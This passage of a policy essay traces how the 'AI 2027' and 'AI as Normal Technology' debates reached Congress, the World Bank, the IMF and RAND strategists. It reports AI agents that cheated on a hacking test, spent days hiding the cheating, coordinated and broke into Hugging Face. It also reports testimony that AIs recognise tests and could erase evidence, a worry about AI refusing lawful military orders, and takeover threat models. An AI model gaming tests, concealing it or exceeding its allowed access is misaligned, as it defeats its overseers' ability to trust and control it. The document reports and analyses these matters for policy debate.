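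Neither Tokuda nor Krishnamoorthi mentioned the scenario in these remarks, and both terms are much older than it is. Tokuda attributed her point to testimony by a witness, Mark Beall. Krishnamoorthi used the forecasters' vocabulary but seems to have had a different danger in mind. He also said that AI should not be released until people know it is safe, whereas the forecasters worry mainly about AI that a company uses only internally.

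Another witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi wrote that Clark said many helpful things but repeatedly held back from saying the most alarming ones. The same post quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought the hearing revealed three connected problems: competition with China, loss of control over superintelligence, and mass unemployment. People had been debating all three for years, so crediting any one document with putting them before Congress would be a mistake.

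Members of the House were still mixing very different concerns a year later. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April roundtable that drifted towards existential fears. One member worried about federal employees giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic images of real people, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. The third concern is almost the reverse of the usual fear about misaligned AI. A government that wanted weapons to obey every order could see a defect in what Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters understand as good alignment.

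In September 2026 the Senate took up the subject more seriously, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had debated Narayanan in *Asterisk* the year before, but none of the three wrote *AI 2027*. A week later Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

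A ban would write the forecasters' concern into law, but their own plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 and then allow it. The narrower bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing has even less in common with the scenario. In a post that Semafor quotes, Cruz described it as legislation on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Narayanan and Kapoor also want better defences against biological attack, so a bill of that kind could appeal to both sides even if neither inspired it.

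### Kokotajlo's testimony

Kokotajlo addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing called "Rogue AI". The hearing was a response to a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

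In his five-minute talk, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo used the incident to explain the central argument of *AI 2027* without naming the scenario. He said AI companies are trying to automate AI research and gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028, which matched the forecast he had published in August. If they succeeded, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations to find out what was going on.

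He gave three reasons why misbehaviour would become harder to notice. AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what they will do elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. And they are getting so good at hacking that they might be able to erase the evidence. He added that the agents in the July incident had received some alignment training and apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

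Kokotajlo proposed much greater transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also proposed moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half their compute for research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. This is somewhat looser than the compute limit his group had proposed in August. To test whether companies that promised to slow down had done so, he suggested checking whether measured progress towards automated research had slowed as well.

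The senators' response was mostly about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that policymakers faced a dilemma, since a slowdown could put the United States at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not join in a pause. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents run loose in its own economy. Gallego's question is a good one, and the forecasters need senators to ask it, because *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on the Chinese government having its own reasons to accept limits. But it doesn't settle whether China would slow its research, since a government can strictly control what the public uses while pushing its laboratories to go faster.

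Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was more interested in liability. His planned bill, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and both would face criminal penalties for hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that some hacking laws would be hard to apply because prosecutors have to prove intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage even if nobody was careless.

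Liability is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's approach than to Kokotajlo's. It makes companies pay for accidents, as earlier industries had to, and leaves them free to develop whatever they like at their own risk. A reader of Kokotajlo's post said liability might be too little, because the reward for building AGI first is enormous and penalties come only some time after the harm. If the harm is an AI takeover, nobody will be able to sue. Liability makes more sense for incidents like the one in July, where the victim survives and can identify the company responsible.

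Some senators showed interest in ideas closer to Kokotajlo's. Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, supported another of Hawley's bills, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. But Roll Call found that most Republicans on the subcommittee stayed close to President Trump's position. The day before the hearing, Trump and the Speaker of the House had met AI executives, who signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to certain safety values. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

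### The World Bank and the IMF

Narayanan presented his side to the World Bank, using slides based on his and Kapoor's essay. The slides reduce the essay to four questions with short answers: AI's effects will arrive "over decades"; work will change a great deal "yet mostly stay the same"; the world has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track; and governments should improve resilience and promote diffusion.

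Narayanan recommended that governments invest in things that automation makes more valuable, such as training, digitised records, open data and energy supplies. He warned against both adopting AI too hastily and obstructing it with bureaucracy. He also told the audience to worry about unchecked capitalism rather than superintelligence, partly because many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments.

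One slide is about radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan noted that nobody seems to have identified a skill that explains this. He suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. A finance ministry deciding how many doctors to train can take this as a useful warning about advice from AI experts, but it is less useful to a ministry that wants to know whether AI could automate AI research.

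The presentation shows that the argument reached people who advise governments, but not that any of them endorsed it or acted on it. In October 2026, Jack Clark presented nearly the opposite view to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank's sister institution. In a lecture in Bangkok, published as *Import AI 477* (2026), he told economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI was starting to speed up science as a whole, including the science that produces better AI.

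Clark's main economic argument was that AI could reverse a half-century decline in research productivity, in which finding new ideas had taken more and more researchers. His evidence included mathematical results and AI-designed drugs in trials. He also cited Anthropic's researchers, who now write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Narayanan would object that code is not the same as research and that the drugs still have to complete their trials. Clark acknowledged his obvious interest in the subject, describing himself as both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people causing it.

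Businesses have received Narayanan and Kapoor warmly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe many conversations with people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who had already been thinking along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. This is better evidence that *AI as Normal Technology* reassured these readers than that it changed their plans, since they already held similar views.

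### The American strategy of 2025

One important passage of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, resembles *AI as Normal Technology*. The passage identifies slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as an obstacle to getting the benefits of AI, and gives healthcare as an example. The plan also encourages open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support.

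But these ideas were common in Washington before the essay, so the overlap does not show that the essay influenced the plan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding had argued in a 2024 book that great powers gain most from a new technology by spreading it through their economies, and Narayanan and Kapoor drew on his work. The plan's purpose is also quite different from theirs. It describes a race for global dominance in AI, which sounds more like the officials in *AI 2027* than like either group of authors. It also supports research on controlling AI and understanding its internal workings, which both sides favour.

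Mazarr and Agachi (2025) thought the US government's AI plan didn't amount to a national strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, published by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, they described the plan as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. They wanted the government to think about the wider AI transition as well.

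David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, came closer to taking sides. In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that their proponents had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well. He rejected a fast takeoff, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, since they don't treat any single release as evidence. Similar performance doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because several companies could automate their research at about the same time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are only months behind.

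### A choice between two futures

Newspapers and magazines did much to link the two documents. Ezra Klein discussed both in the *New York Times* as part of a wider reassessment in the summer of 2025. That August, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and researcher Selina Xu warned in the same newspaper that Silicon Valley was so preoccupied with AGI that it was neglecting what existing AI could do. They thought China was paying more attention to practical uses. In September, *The Economist* asked what would happen if AI was just a "normal" technology.

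This framing helped both documents find readers. According to Asterisk, which published the joint statement, each was read much more widely than its authors had expected. But the framing could mislead policymakers. A minister who thinks of the two accounts as optimism and pessimism, or as hype and scepticism, may look for a compromise about halfway between them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would misrepresent their view. They add in their guide that their expectations about AI and jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists who study the subject predict. An official who thought of them as sceptics might conclude that little needed to be done about employment.

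They also wrote that policies both sides can support matter more than shared beliefs. In their view, even the relatively easy policies would be very hard to carry out, and if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence prefer. This is a fair point, but if governments are that slow, the forecasters have a stronger reason to want them to start early.

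The framing spread to other countries mainly through the press, including the British magazine *Prospect*. Governments abroad have adopted policies that resemble one account or the other, but these are difficult to trace to either. In August 2025, for example, China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. This is a diffusion policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably consider its target unrealistic. The surveys of doctors and lawyers also show that a figure for how widely people use AI can reveal little about what they use it for.

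### Keeping options open

In 2026 strategists began to ask what a government should do while it doesn't know which account is right. The think tank CNAS (2025) had argued the previous December that experts' disagreement over AGI "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. An essay published by Kritik Bakis, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), split the problem into three questions: whether AI will become superintelligent or develop more slowly and unevenly, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and how determined China is to win at the frontier. Even with only two possible answers to each question, there are eight combinations, and the debate between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly about the first question.

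RAND has published several strategies for this kind of uncertainty. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living alongside it that leaves them in control of their own affairs, and enough stability between rival powers to develop it. Fudan University in Shanghai published a sympathetic commentary on their paper, which treats the ability to keep options open as humanity's last strategic card. The commentary is about RAND's proposal, not the two accounts, but it suggests that the approach can appeal to people in both the United States and China.

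Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Other RAND papers are closer to the normal technology view. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls the competition with China a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint towards AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience to ordinary AI accidents as part of national competitiveness and argues that even modest advantages in resilience could add up over time.

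The most ambitious of these strategies appeared in September. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, gives a detailed summary of RAND's "Freedom of Action" plan, whose purpose is to secure American advantage and ensure that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence with its agency intact. RAND's researchers compare seven possible strategies. The last column of this table, which relates them to the debate, goes beyond Clark's summary:

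| Strategy | What the United States would do | Nearest position in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals | The race that *AI 2027* warns against |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Parts of *AI 2040: Plan A* |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, evaluations, incident reports and the capacity to recover | Narayanan and Kapoor, and much of the joint statement |
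| Moratorium | Seek a verified worldwide halt above a set threshold | The delay in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes | Neither side |
| Continuity of society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails | Neither side |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid development to make AI safe | Neither side |

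RAND doesn't choose among the strategies, because the best one depends on five things that nobody knows: how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress AI programmes by force or by controlling technology. The two accounts disagree most clearly about the first. Even a president who was certain that AI 2027 was right about it wouldn't know what to do, because a moratorium is possible if countries can agree to hold back, but otherwise anyone who wants restraint has to impose it.

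RAND proposes that the government spend money now so that it has more options later. The government would invest in AI safety, build tools to verify international agreements, track what AI companies are doing at home and abroad, and write emergency plans. This might appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a verification system would cost $1 billion and would save $100 billion, but only if superintelligence is near. It is worth building if the chance of that is above 1%. Kokotajlo and Erdil give different odds of an early intelligence explosion, but both put them far above 1%, so both would build it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the probabilities, but they could still support such a system because building it restricts nobody.

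Waiting to keep options open can itself decide the matter, though, because some options expire. As Cotra pointed out to Narayanan, a government can't recall an open model that people have downloaded. If verification takes several years to develop and AI takes over AI research in 2027, a government that starts developing it in 2027 will not have it ready in time. The approach also gives little guidance about the measures the two sides disagree over most. Slowing AI research preserves the option of stopping before superintelligence, but a country may lose benefits, or a lead over China, that it can't recover later.

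RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants had to manage severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. They were asked what governments would need before a crisis that threatened social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control at once. The forecasters had used similar exercises to write *AI 2027*, but RAND specialises in war games, so the resemblance isn't evidence that it copied them. Such games are good for finding missing plans, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the disruption is. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say the same of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

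The US government has not obviously followed the advice in RAND's papers. Clark thinks American strategy is mostly acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts. There were small signs of change in the autumn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies must own the risks they create and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The think tank IFP had recommended in August that the two governments use their talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A warning system is a much smaller step, but it would give officials in both countries a reason to talk when something goes wrong.

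The strategists who advise governments increasingly plan for both accounts, while elected politicians have mostly reacted to events. The Senate held its September hearing because AI agents had broken into a company in July, and Hawley's liability bill deals with that kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise this as the way societies have usually learned to regulate a technology. Kokotajlo thought the break-in was useful because it was survivable. He told the senators that if the same thing happened in a year or two with far more capable AI, people might not notice until it was too late.
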